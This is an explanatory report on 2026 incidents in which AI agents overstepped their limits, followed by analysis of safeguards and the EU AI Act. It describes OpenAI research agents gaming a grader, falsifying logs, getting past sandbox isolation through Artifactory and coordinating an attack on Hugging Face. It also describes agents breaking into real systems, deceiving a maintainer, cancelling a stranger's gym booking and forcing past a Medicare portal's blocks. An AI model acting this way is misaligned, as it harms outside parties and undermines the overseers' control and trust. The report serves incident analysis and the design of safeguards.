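Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the peak hour for joining. The model classified 97 as interested in the grader and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. It labeled the grader as the main motive for roughly 60% and solutions or records as the main motive for roughly 30%. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

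OpenAI says more simply that the agents were trying to find the answers online. The two accounts overlap, since most agents had both motives. Wijk and colleagues' account is probably more accurate, because many of the agents had already concluded that their exercises had no solution.

On either account, the agents' goal was misaligned. OpenAI wanted to measure hacking skill, but the agents tried to appear skilled. Their actions were also unauthorised, and many agents recognised this. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra". They don't seem to have wanted to damage Hugging Face, though. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

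### How each layer failed

Model training was partly counterproductive. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it exactly and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI reviewed the training runs behind the incident and found that this kind of cheating had increased as the runs went on. Some agents still showed restraint. One refused to join the attack because it was malicious, and another decided not to delete or reboot Hugging Face's machines, though it kept exploring them with stolen credentials.

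Each agent was instructed to use only the intended flaw and warned that it would fail if it used another method, but the agents disregarded these instructions. The warning may even have contributed to the attack, because the agents focused on the grader to avoid being disqualified.

The sandboxes blocked direct connections to the internet, but the agents bypassed this isolation by getting Artifactory to make requests on their behalf. Artifactory was, in effect, a confused deputy. It also connected the sandboxes to one another, so by misusing it the agents bypassed both the barrier to the internet and the barriers between agents.

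Permissions were in place, but they were too broad at first, and agents later bypassed them. Sharing one login among many runs violated least privilege, the principle of giving an agent only the access its task needs. Following that principle would not have been enough, because after OpenAI withdrew the shared login, agents built the July message board using only the minimal permissions needed to install software. Each agent's access looked reasonable for its own task, but the service let all of them see traces of the others' activity.

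Monitoring was incomplete and too slow. The security tools raised alarms on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, but neither account mentions one during the attack. OpenAI also had monitors that read chains of thought, but it had mainly used them on internal coding work, not on research runs like these. The agents wrote openly about cheating, so there would have been plenty of evidence for these monitors to flag.

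Agents also tampered with records that a monitor might use. Wijk and colleagues found that an agent had falsified the record of a command or its output in about 7% of the transcripts, always in small tests. OpenAI maintains that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The two accounts may refer to different logs, and neither settles whether agents can alter the logs that monitors use. If they can, the log and the monitor can fail together.

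People responded, but too slowly. The staff on call knew about the message board on 27 June, but when OpenAI repaired Artifactory on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand that the board existed or why it mattered. They treated the problem as a break-in to one service, and testing resumed two days after the alarm. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

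The agents did not raise the alarm either. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered telling a human, but none did. Some wrote that they had no way to report the problem. A reporting channel would be easy to provide, although these agents did not look for another way to report it.

### The safeguards that OpenAI had left out

OpenAI argues that the safeguards in its public products, such as classifiers that flag dangerous activity, would have detected the incident. The classifiers would probably also have flagged an honest attempt at the exercises, since the exercises consist of hacking. A company that wants to measure a model's full hacking ability has to turn such classifiers off and contain the model in some other way.

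OpenAI also tested the effect of its product instructions and harness. In preliminary experiments, agents' tendency to attack infrastructure outside the exercise fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. That is a large improvement, but it may not be enough when thousands of agents run at once. Suppose 20,000 agents each have a 2% chance of attacking shared infrastructure, so that about 400 do. If the chance falls a hundredfold, to 0.02%, the expected number is four. If the agents act independently, the chance that none of them does it is

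(1 − 0.0002)^20,000 ≈ 0.018, or about 2%.

There would still be a 98% chance that at least one agent attacked. If that agent could post its method where others would read it, the low rate for a single agent would no longer describe the risk from the group. The improvement would be much more reassuring if the agents could not communicate.

Two other safeguards depend on detection. OpenAI's coding product can have a second model review risky actions before they happen, and in preliminary tests that model would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. OpenAI also says its current chain-of-thought monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. Both claims may be true, but when an alarm reached people on 27 June, they let the test continue.

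OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Under such a rule, the default on 27 June would have been to stop. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds.

OpenAI ran these checks itself, already knowing what the agents had done. Wijk and colleagues did not verify the results because their agreement with the company excluded the effectiveness of safeguards. The incident therefore can't show how often agents would get past the full set of safeguards in an ordinary product.

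The incident is much better evidence about the layers that were in place. OpenAI relied on isolation, permissions, alarms and human response because it had removed other protections, and together these layers did not contain the agents. A single incident gives no failure rate, because neither account records how often the same layers worked. But the behaviour first appeared when agents were trying to fill in a spreadsheet and find a protein file, so it was not peculiar to a hacking test.

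### A cascade with a common cause

Part of the explanation is that the agents shared the same weaknesses. Nearly all ran on one model, and many had exercises they could not solve. The 198 unsolved exercises made up 22% of the test but 93% of the exercises the agents discussed on the message board. Agents also made the same discoveries independently. For example, the agent that founded the main board on 8 July did not know that others had started one about five hours earlier.

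The rebuild of Artifactory accidentally tested this explanation. It erased all the messages, so the problem should have ended if it had existed only in them, but agents had a new board within about two days. They did not start entirely afresh, however, because OpenAI had trained the research model while the earlier boards existed, and the model may have kept the habit of looking for such channels.

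The simplest explanation for the timing of the attack is that one agent's discovery of a way into Hugging Face spread through the board and changed what the other agents did. Only about 20% of the agents on the board were working on Hugging Face before that agent confirmed the way in, and within hours over 90% were. (The total of 700 is a smaller share of the 1,200 because many agents were not active on the board at that point.) A shared weakness does not explain the timing, because the agents had already had the same model and much the same incentives for days.

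The agents' own reasoning supports this. One acknowledged that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond its task, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 100 agents whose reasons for joining Wijk and colleagues had classified, 25 cited an assignment from another agent or a division of labour, and 21 cited wanting to help their peers. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, so the change in behaviour after the discovery is stronger evidence than the quotations.

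One particularly influential agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often delegated parts to others. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work from this agent, directly or indirectly. It also appointed recruiters to find agents with little time left and persuade them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own results but produce information for other agents.

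The mistaken belief about the grader spread too. It probably had more than one origin, since copies of one model could misread the same paper in the same way, but agents also passed it on as established fact. A newcomer that took over the work of the board's founder received notes stating that the grader was strict about how an agent obtained its flag. This was a false consensus, like the AI Village agents' belief in a contact list that did not exist.

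Restraint could spread by the same route. An agent with access to someone's email account asked the board for permission to write to the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get access), and the first agent dropped it.

Faults can also spread without agents talking to each other. On 19 July, agents running on a different research model found cryptographic keys and code that the earlier attackers had left in Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator rights. Ending the earlier runs had not removed the danger, because the keys and code were still available to other agents.

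The incident was both a common-cause failure and a cascade. Shared training and impossible exercises led many agents to look for ways to cheat, and the agents used the message board to combine their efforts into a joint attack. OpenAI's repair in early July cut the connection between agents for about two days but left the model and the exercises unchanged.

It is harder to say how much each cause contributed. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. But nobody ran the same agents on the same exercises without a message board. Laboratory experiments on spreading errors can include that kind of comparison.

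### How reliable the investigation is

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits for their analysis. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their text, but they stated that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted otherwise. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, the origins of the behaviour in training, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

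Their figures for the scale of the incident are fairly solid. To check whether OpenAI had given them all the transcripts, they picked 100 messages from the board at random, looked for the agents that wrote them, and identified the probable author of 99. They estimate that their transcripts contain a little over 90% of the activity on the board, with most of the gaps due to crashes and incomplete recordings.

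The investigators' findings about what the agents were thinking are less certain. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process), so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

In one case, an agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had another copy of Sol review the case, it suggested that the summary might have overstated the problem, partly because the other agents on the board had approved the change. One example does not give an error rate, but it shows how a monitor can share the blind spot of the agent it checks.

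### Lu and Bengio's proposed architecture

The computer scientists Qinghua Lu and Yoshua Bengio have tried to turn incidents like this one into a general design. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, compared it with cases from Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and a gym-booking agent, and drew up a table of ten failure modes. They sorted these according to where the main weakness lay:

| Main location | Failure modes |
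|---|---|
| The model | Gaming the stated goal; deception |
| The surrounding system | Inadequate isolation; excessive access to tools and services; weak identity checks; weak enforcement of permissions; inadequate monitoring |
| Both | Uncontrolled coordination between agents; unclear limits on what is authorised; failure to stop or ask for help |

The OpenAI incident illustrates most of the ten failures in the table. The table is useful because it helps readers avoid blaming the model or the infrastructure alone. But it lists uncontrolled coordination as one failure among ten, although this is the only one specifically about how agents affect one another. In this incident, uncontrolled coordination made several of the other failures worse, because an agent that found a weak permission could tell hundreds of others about it.

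In Lu and Bengio's proposed architecture, an agent proposes an action, and other components assess it before anything consequential happens. They check its likely effects, whether the agent has the authority to take it, and whether it has the right target. The harness then allows the action, restricts it, requests a new plan, refers the decision to a person, or switches to a safe fallback. In the July incident, the target check could have caught an agent's request to Hugging Face, because the agent's exercise concerned a different machine.

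One of the checks would come from a model that Bengio and colleagues call the Scientist AI Predictor. It would estimate the consequences of an action but have no goals of its own, and its training would not reward it for how its predictions affect the world. This is meant to remove any incentive to manipulate people or hide information. The Predictor would also learn to treat a statement as evidence that someone made it, not as proof that it is true. Agents that treated messages this way might have recorded that "another agent claims the grader reads our transcripts" and looked for evidence before acting on the claim.

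The design also includes a monitor outside the agent's reach. It would receive copies of the agent's actions and network traffic through a one-way channel and report to an independent person or control system. There is good reason for this separation, since on 19 July agents obtained credentials belonging to OpenAI's own security monitoring tool.

Lu and Bengio propose the architecture but report no tests of it. Much would depend on which actions count as consequential. Trying to run commands on another company's server clearly counts, but in the note of 12 May the agent only asked for a missing file, and a system that checked each action separately would probably have allowed it. To catch the note, the system would have to detect that the agent was writing to other agents it was not supposed to be able to reach.

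## Four smaller incidents of unauthorised action

Four other incidents, made public between July and September 2026, involved far fewer agents than the attack on Hugging Face, so it is easier to see which safeguard was missing. One happened to a gym customer, and the other three happened while a developer or a government institute was training or testing models.

### A stranger's place on a gym waitlist

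On 10 August ABC News reported that Andrew, an Australian who works in the AI industry, had used a personal agent to book gym classes. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a harness for such agents, with Claude Opus 4.6 as its model, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). It could use Andrew's account, which gave it authority over his own bookings. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that the agent first found a flaw that let it book classes months beyond the normal limit.

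Andrew then asked the agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on a waitlist. Lu and Bengio recount that the agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and tested this by removing the first person in the queue, which moved Andrew up to third. He told the agent to undo the change, but it replied, "bad news — I can't add them back", as quoted in Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*.

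The missing safeguard was a check that the person cancelling a booking owned it. The agent could also have prevented the harm by answering Andrew's question. He had asked whether it could move him up, and "yes, but only by cancelling someone else" would have been a full reply. Instead the agent tested the idea on the live system, which cancelled another person's booking.

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) repeated the Five Eyes advice to restrict agents to low-risk tasks, and told people to review what their agents do, particularly where other users may be affected. Booking a gym class is already a very low-risk task, so the restriction would not have helped. Reviewing the agent's actions would have, provided Andrew's harness could detect which ones affected other customers.

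### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. It found six in which a Claude model had entered a real organisation's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) groups these runs into three incidents, each involving a different model and organisation.

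The models were playing capture-the-flag, an exercise in which an agent breaks into a machine on a fictional network to find a hidden piece of information. Their instructions stated that they were in a simulation without internet access and set no limit on where they could look. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the internet connection open. The models had authority to attack anything in the simulation, but they had false information about where it ended.

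Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, was attacking a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real website. In four runs it had trouble reaching the fictional company, found the real one and broke in. It took credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs the model eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two, it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise.

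Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. Early in the run, it wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then dismissed this concern, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which it treated as proof that the environment was staged. It also tried to raise money for a phone number so that it could open an email account, which should have made it doubt that conclusion.

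The newest model, an internal research version, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later noticed that the machine belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

Anthropic considers the pattern consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but cautions that this was not a controlled comparison. The models faced different scenarios, with different clues that their targets were real, and the two newer models had only one run each. A model that stops half the time could easily stop in a single run, so the newest model's restraint is encouraging but weak evidence of improvement.

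Closing the internet connection would have prevented all six break-ins, whatever the models believed. Anthropic also thinks that a prompt explaining which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. It says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour, but reports no test of this. The earliest incidents happened in April, but Anthropic didn't identify any until 24 July. The two affected organisations it had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything.

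### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem in its own tests, although it had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' classifiers, for the same reason as OpenAI. Between 25 and 28 July, some of the agents went beyond their assigned task of solving a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs.

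Most of these actions came from one sustained effort by an agent running on Mythos 5. Lu and Bengio explain that it found a real software project with a name similar to its simulated target's, and inferred that compromising the project could help it reach the target. It submitted malicious code and invented several people to vouch for it. After the project's maintainer identified the code as harmful, the agent kept pressing for approval, but the maintainer refused.

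AISI had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online, as the law firm Pinsent Masons noted from the institute's technical report. AISI had previously seen no clear need for such instructions when a model had alignment training. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. The mistake explains only part of the misbehaviour, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the information they needed.

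If AISI had limited internet access to only the sites that supplied the tools, the agent could not have contacted the maintainer. Dedicated real-time monitoring of the test might have stopped the agent sooner. General security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July, when it detected data leaving through an anonymity network. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alert.

The rate also differed widely between models. Nine of the ten runs were by Mythos 5, or 21% of its 43 runs. One was by GPT-5.6 Sol, about 3% of its 35, and the five other models had none in their 44. But the runs were not independent, because one agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. If some of the nine runs went wrong because of what an earlier agent had left behind, 21% overstates how often Mythos 5 would do this by itself.

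### The Medicare statistics portal

The fourth agent was an experimental model that OpenAI had asked to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia, according to News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). On 18 June (19 June in Australia), the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

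The portal offers aggregate statistics to researchers, and the agent was authorised to use it as they would. But when the portal refused its requests, the agent got around the blocks. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese telling reporters that it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". The agent examined source code and accessed internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened individual patient records.

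A properly secured portal would have stopped the agent, since the flaw let anyone give the server instructions without an account or password. Tighter network restrictions and live monitoring at OpenAI might also have stopped it, and the company has since strengthened both. OpenAI admits in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that the access was unauthorised and that it should have responded better.

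The response was very slow. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August but did not report it until 10 September, 12 weeks after the breach. It sent the report to an email address meant for tip-offs from the public. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, opened the message about 36 hours later and took the portal offline on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September.

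OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts", as quoted in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Yet OpenAI got an important point wrong in the notice, where it reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. At a hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, conceded that it is "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

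Kwon agreed at the hearing that the government might never have discovered the breach by itself, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Albanese said investigators would also examine why government systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

### What failed in each case

The goal fails if an agent pursues its task in a way that the people responsible for it would reject. The boundary fails if nobody has correctly told the agent where its authority ends. Enforcement fails if nothing holds the agent to that limit, and detection fails if nobody notices in time to act. Each case involved several of these failures, but a different one seems most important in each.

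| Case | Goal | Boundary | Enforcement | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym | The agent gained a place at a stranger's expense | Nobody stated it, though most people would know it | Main failure: the service did not check who owned the booking | The agent reported the act at once, but could not undo it |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7 continued after recognising a real target | Main failure: the instructions wrongly ruled out internet access | The connection was open, and the targets had weak security | Anthropic found the earliest incidents months later |
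| AISI | Main failure: an agent deceived people to complete a test | AISI set no explicit limits on conduct online | Internet access was open by choice | Monitoring caught the activity after about three days |
| Medicare | The agent persisted after refusals | The refusals made it fairly clear | The agent got around the portal's blocks | Main failure: nobody noticed for about eight weeks |

Some of these placements are debatable. ASD, for example, classifies the gym case as specification gaming, a form of goal misalignment in which an agent achieves the stated objective through a loophole that conflicts with the user's intention. That is right if Andrew's goal included treating other members fairly, as it presumably did. If he only wanted a better place in the queue, the agent pursued the right goal by unauthorised means. An ownership check would have stopped the cancellation either way.

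The Medicare break-in could equally be classed under enforcement. Detection seems more important because officials rated the intrusion as low-impact, but the delay left a known type of flaw open on a government server for almost three months.

### Why alignment and permissions are not substitutes

Better alignment would probably have helped most in the AISI case. The agent had permission to use the internet, which covered both downloading a tool and writing to a maintainer. Narrower permissions can allow one without the other, but some jobs require an agent to write to strangers. In those jobs, permissions can control whom the agent writes to, but whether it tells the truth depends on the model's honesty or on someone reviewing its messages.

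The Anthropic case is nearly the reverse. A well-aligned model may do harm while trying to follow instructions if it has been misled into thinking its target is a simulated company, which would be harmless to attack. Anthropic therefore considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. This seems fair for the early part of each run, but less so for Opus 4.7's decision to continue. Even the newest model stopped only after it had broken in. Blocking internet access would have worked from the start, whatever the model believed.

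Different parties also control the two safeguards, since the gym could not retrain Andrew's agent and Andrew could not repair the gym's software. A gym can't rely on good behaviour because it has to expect poorly trained agents and people who would gladly cancel a stranger's booking. A person whose agent visits hundreds of websites can't rely on all of them being secure, but an agent that asks before affecting other people protects those people when a website's checks are missing.

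### Checking authority for each action

Many services put most of their effort into authentication, which means establishing who a user is. Lu and Bengio list weaknesses in authentication separately from weaknesses in authorisation, which means deciding what that user may do. The gym's failure was in authorisation. The request came from Andrew's account, so a stronger password or a code sent to his phone would have made no difference.

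To handle a cancellation safely, the booking system needs to check who is making the request, whether the booking belongs to that person, and whether the gym's rules allow the change. Andrew's bookings months in advance would have passed the ownership check because they were his own, so only a check against the gym's time limit would have stopped them. The system has to make these checks on every request because the same login can be used for both permitted and forbidden actions.

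Websites often have no trouble without such checks because the screen doesn't offer the forbidden action. A customer sees a "cancel" button only beside his own bookings and has no reason to look further. But Lu and Bengio note that Andrew's agent could use operations that the normal interface didn't show. Hiding a button doesn't block the action, and agents may find such gaps much more often than customers do.

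Authentication mattered more in Anthropic's tests, where the models got into real systems through weak passwords and services that required no login. An authority check prevents little once an intruder has logged in as an administrator, because administrators may do almost anything. The Medicare portal shows that a service needs limits even when it has no reason to identify its visitors. Anyone may read published statistics, so the portal has to confine every request to those statistics.

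Agents often act through their users' accounts, so knowing which account took an action reveals less about who decided on it. The gym's system could not distinguish what Andrew had requested from what the agent had decided for itself. If agents had their own identities, as Singapore's framework recommends, a service could ask the user to confirm any action that affects someone else.

### Which failures spread

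The gym incident affected only one waitlist. The Medicare breach seems to have stopped at the portal, since Albanese said the available evidence showed no broader compromise of the network. OpenAI's models also accessed systems at three other Australian agencies, but in the published accounts these incidents look like repeated behaviour by similar models rather than a fault that spread from one agency to another.

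Two of Anthropic's three incidents each stayed within one organisation. The four Opus 4.7 runs resemble a common-cause failure, because the same model faced the same open connection and the same misleading company name each time. Mythos 5's package, by contrast, spread to organisations the model had no information about. It ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. One was a security company's malware scanner, which exposed credentials that the model then used to enter more of that company's infrastructure.

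The registry's security systems removed the package, a recovery control that limited the spread but came too late for those 15 systems. Isolation can work sooner, as in the AISI case, where a member of the public who was suspicious of the agent's code opened it in an environment built to contain such code, and AISI found no resulting harm. The security company's scanner ran a different agent's code with access to credentials. A scanner has to open dangerous files to be useful, so the important safeguard is to keep anything valuable away from it.

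In the AISI case, the unauthorised behaviour spread between agents but did little damage outside. Later agents reused what an earlier one had left on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and one agent planted instructions for other AI systems to find. The maintainer's refusal stopped one harmful act but did not affect those instructions. AISI had to work with GitHub to remove what the agent had left there.

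### What incident counts leave out

Similar reports have continued. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that a Meta model breached an outside company during a test and that Moonshot's Kimi K3 used an unintended internet connection to look up answers. OpenAI has described incidents in tests run by outside laboratories. By early October it had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving misaligned agents.

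ITWeb reports that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database has recorded 30 incidents involving autonomous agents since 2022, including deleted databases, intrusions and financial transactions. Such a list is useful for learning how things go wrong. But it can't show whether safeguards work, because it gives neither the number of agents running nor the number of harms that safeguards prevented. The number of known incidents is roughly

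tasks run × share with a harmful attempt × share that safeguards miss × share that become public.

Suppose agents perform a million tasks in one year and attempt something harmful in 0.1% of them. Safeguards miss 10% of the 1,000 attempts, so 100 do harm, and 10 of those become public. The next year, agents perform ten million tasks and make 10,000 harmful attempts. Better safeguards miss 2%, so 200 do harm, and 30 of those (15%) become public. The number of publicly known incidents has tripled, even though safeguards miss a smaller share of harmful attempts.

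The last factor in the formula can change for reasons unrelated to safety. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI confirmed only after a Reuters report that its agents had taken over a German wiki. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, while OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. A review that followed the Hugging Face attack uncovered the Medicare breach. When a company starts looking for such incidents, it will seem to become more dangerous, at least for a while.

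It is also unclear what counts as one incident. Anthropic's disclosure covers three incidents, six runs and at least 15 affected computers. The OECD's incident monitor has two entries for the same three breaches, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026) and *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). The AI Incident Database lists the Medicare breach alongside cases that don't involve agents, such as a phishing campaign. OpenAI has separately disclosed 53 cases of agents uploading users' images to outside platforms, more than the Vienna database's total for all companies.

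Knowing the number of runs helps in judging a safeguard only if those runs gave it something to stop. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 are about one in 23,500, but this does not mean that its safeguards worked in all the others, because in most of them the model may never have come near a real system. AISI's 122 runs are a better starting point because all the agents had internet access. To measure a safeguard's effect, AISI could clear away anything that earlier agents had left online, repeat the runs with explicit limits on internet use and no other changes, and see how far the number of bad runs falls below ten.

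## The EU AI Act and OpenAI's pauses as forms of precaution

Incident counts can't yet show how well safeguards work, so governments and AI companies have to decide what to restrict without that evidence. The best-known guide to such decisions is the precautionary principle from environmental law. The European Union's AI Act makes a version of it legally binding. OpenAI followed its own version when it paused training twice in 2026 and shelved a model it had planned to release.

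### The precautionary principle and its critics

The weak form of the precautionary principle holds that uncertainty about a danger is no reason to delay protection against it. The Rio Declaration of 1992 takes this form, but only for cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The strong form shifts the burden of proof to whoever proposes a risky activity, who must first show that it is safe. The usual example is the Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners issued in 1998.

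For the drinks wholesaler, the weak form would justify tight limits on a new payment agent, while the strong form would require the firm to keep the agent switched off until it could show that the agent won't pay anyone wrongly.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form forbids every option, including inaction, because every option carries some risk that nobody has ruled out. If the wholesaler leaves the agent off, an employee with 45 seconds per request approves the invoices, and nobody has shown that to be safe either. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they focus on one vivid risk and treat the status quo as harmless. He considers the weak form sensible, but it doesn't specify how much protection to adopt.

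One reply is to confine the strong form to catastrophic or irreversible harm. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), Stephen Gardiner argued for choosing the option with the least bad worst case when nobody can reliably estimate the probabilities, the riskier options offer little that people care about beyond what the safe one guarantees, and some of those riskier options could end in an unacceptable disaster. Sunstein himself supports a narrower principle for catastrophes. An agent that controls the gates of a dam might meet Gardiner's conditions, though a surplus of bottles would not.

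This reply works when only one option could end in catastrophe, but it helps much less when both could. It is also hard to apply to cascading failures, because a cascade's first step may look trivial.

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that regulators facing cascading risks may have to act early on limited information, because the same intervention may no longer work later. They compare this to closing borders in a pandemic, which is most effective before the disease has spread. Suppose a bottler's agent wrongly announces that a batch of lemonade is contaminated, and the warning reaches two shops five minutes later. Each shop's agent cancels its orders and, five minutes after receiving the warning, passes it to two more shops. If no shop is warned twice, the warning reaches 30 shops within 20 minutes of the announcement and 8,190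 within an hour.

A halt after 20 minutes would prevent much of the trouble. But someone who orders it that early may not know whether the warning is false, and if the lemonade is contaminated, the halt will keep it on sale. Sunstein's objection applies here too, and the person has only minutes to answer it.

### How the AI Act defines systemic risk

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. It regulates AI systems mainly by their use, and general-purpose models by their capability. An agent counts as an AI system because the definition covers software that operates with some autonomy and produces outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. The model inside the agent can also fall under the rules for general-purpose models.

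The strictest of those rules apply to models with systemic risk, which Article 3(65) defines as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, through either the models' reach or actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to be "propagated at scale across the value chain", which runs from the company that trains a model, through the firms that build products on it, to the organisations that use those products.

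Kolt and colleagues argue that this definition largely ignores the unpredictable and cascading nature of risks in connected systems. Their criticism is only half right, because they quote the definition's wording on foreseeable harm but omit its wording on propagation. Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, also mentions a chain reaction that could affect an entire city. Their criticism is stronger on unpredictability, since "reasonably foreseeable" excludes harm that nobody could have expected.

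The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train it. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but it has to make the case, and the European Commission decides. This resembles the strong form of the precautionary principle, except that a developer who fails to make the case can still sell the model but has more duties.

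### Duties for models and for high-risk systems

Article 55 sets out those duties. The developer must evaluate the model, including through adversarial tests in which people try to make it misbehave. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, track serious incidents and report them without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. These duties apply whether the model is used in a chatbot or in a thousand purchasing agents.

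Articles 14 and 15 apply to high-risk AI systems, which are defined mostly by their purpose. Examples include software for screening job applicants or judging creditworthiness, and safety components in the electricity supply. The wholesaler's ordering and payment agents would not normally count as high-risk, although the model they run on may be subject to Article 55.

Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output, and stop it safely with a stop button or something similar. Suppose an employer's recruitment agent tells other companies' agents that an applicant forged her degree. The employer can stop its own agent, but the other agents will still have the accusation.

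Article 15 comes closer to requiring a barrier between agents. A high-risk system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from its interaction with people or other systems. The provider may achieve this through redundancy, such as a backup or fail-safe plan. But the article doesn't require the backup to differ from the main system, so a provider could use two copies of one model that both accept the same forged document as genuine.

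### Where several providers' agents meet

Suppose the false accusation began with a university's records agent, which misread a certificate number. Three recruitment companies' agents then rejected the applicant, each citing the warning from the one before. Article 15 gives each recruitment company a reason to check incoming claims, but nobody is required to test the four agents together or to be able to stop the whole chain.

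Article 25 requires a provider to have a written agreement with any supplier whose tools or components it builds into a high-risk system, but an outside agent that only sends a message is not obviously a component. Article 73 leaves a similar gap in reporting. It requires a provider to report a serious incident once it has established a causal link between the incident and its own system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. After a failure involving several companies' agents, each company could check its logs, conclude that its agent acted properly on the information it received, and not report the incident.

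If all four agents ran on the same model, Article 55 would require the model's developer to look for weaknesses that could cause widespread harm. The Act therefore deals better with a flaw shared by agents on one model than with a failure that cascades between models from different developers. Liability is also unclear. *Governing AI Agents* (Mohanty, 2026) concludes that there is no settled framework for dividing responsibility among the companies that build, supply and run agents.

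It is also unclear how the Act applies to models still under development. The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, yet Article 55 requires developers to assess systemic risks from development. This uncertainty matters because most of the agents in the July attack ran on an unreleased research model.

### Enforcement powers and deferred duties

The EU has brought the Act into effect in stages, and it amended the timetable in July 2026 with a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The National Law Review describes the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

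| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models, including Article 55 |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment software |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as lifts |

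The Commission can now demand documents from model developers and evaluate their models itself. If an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Requiring mitigation takes substantial grounds but not proof of harm, so the test is a fairly demanding version of the weak form of precaution.

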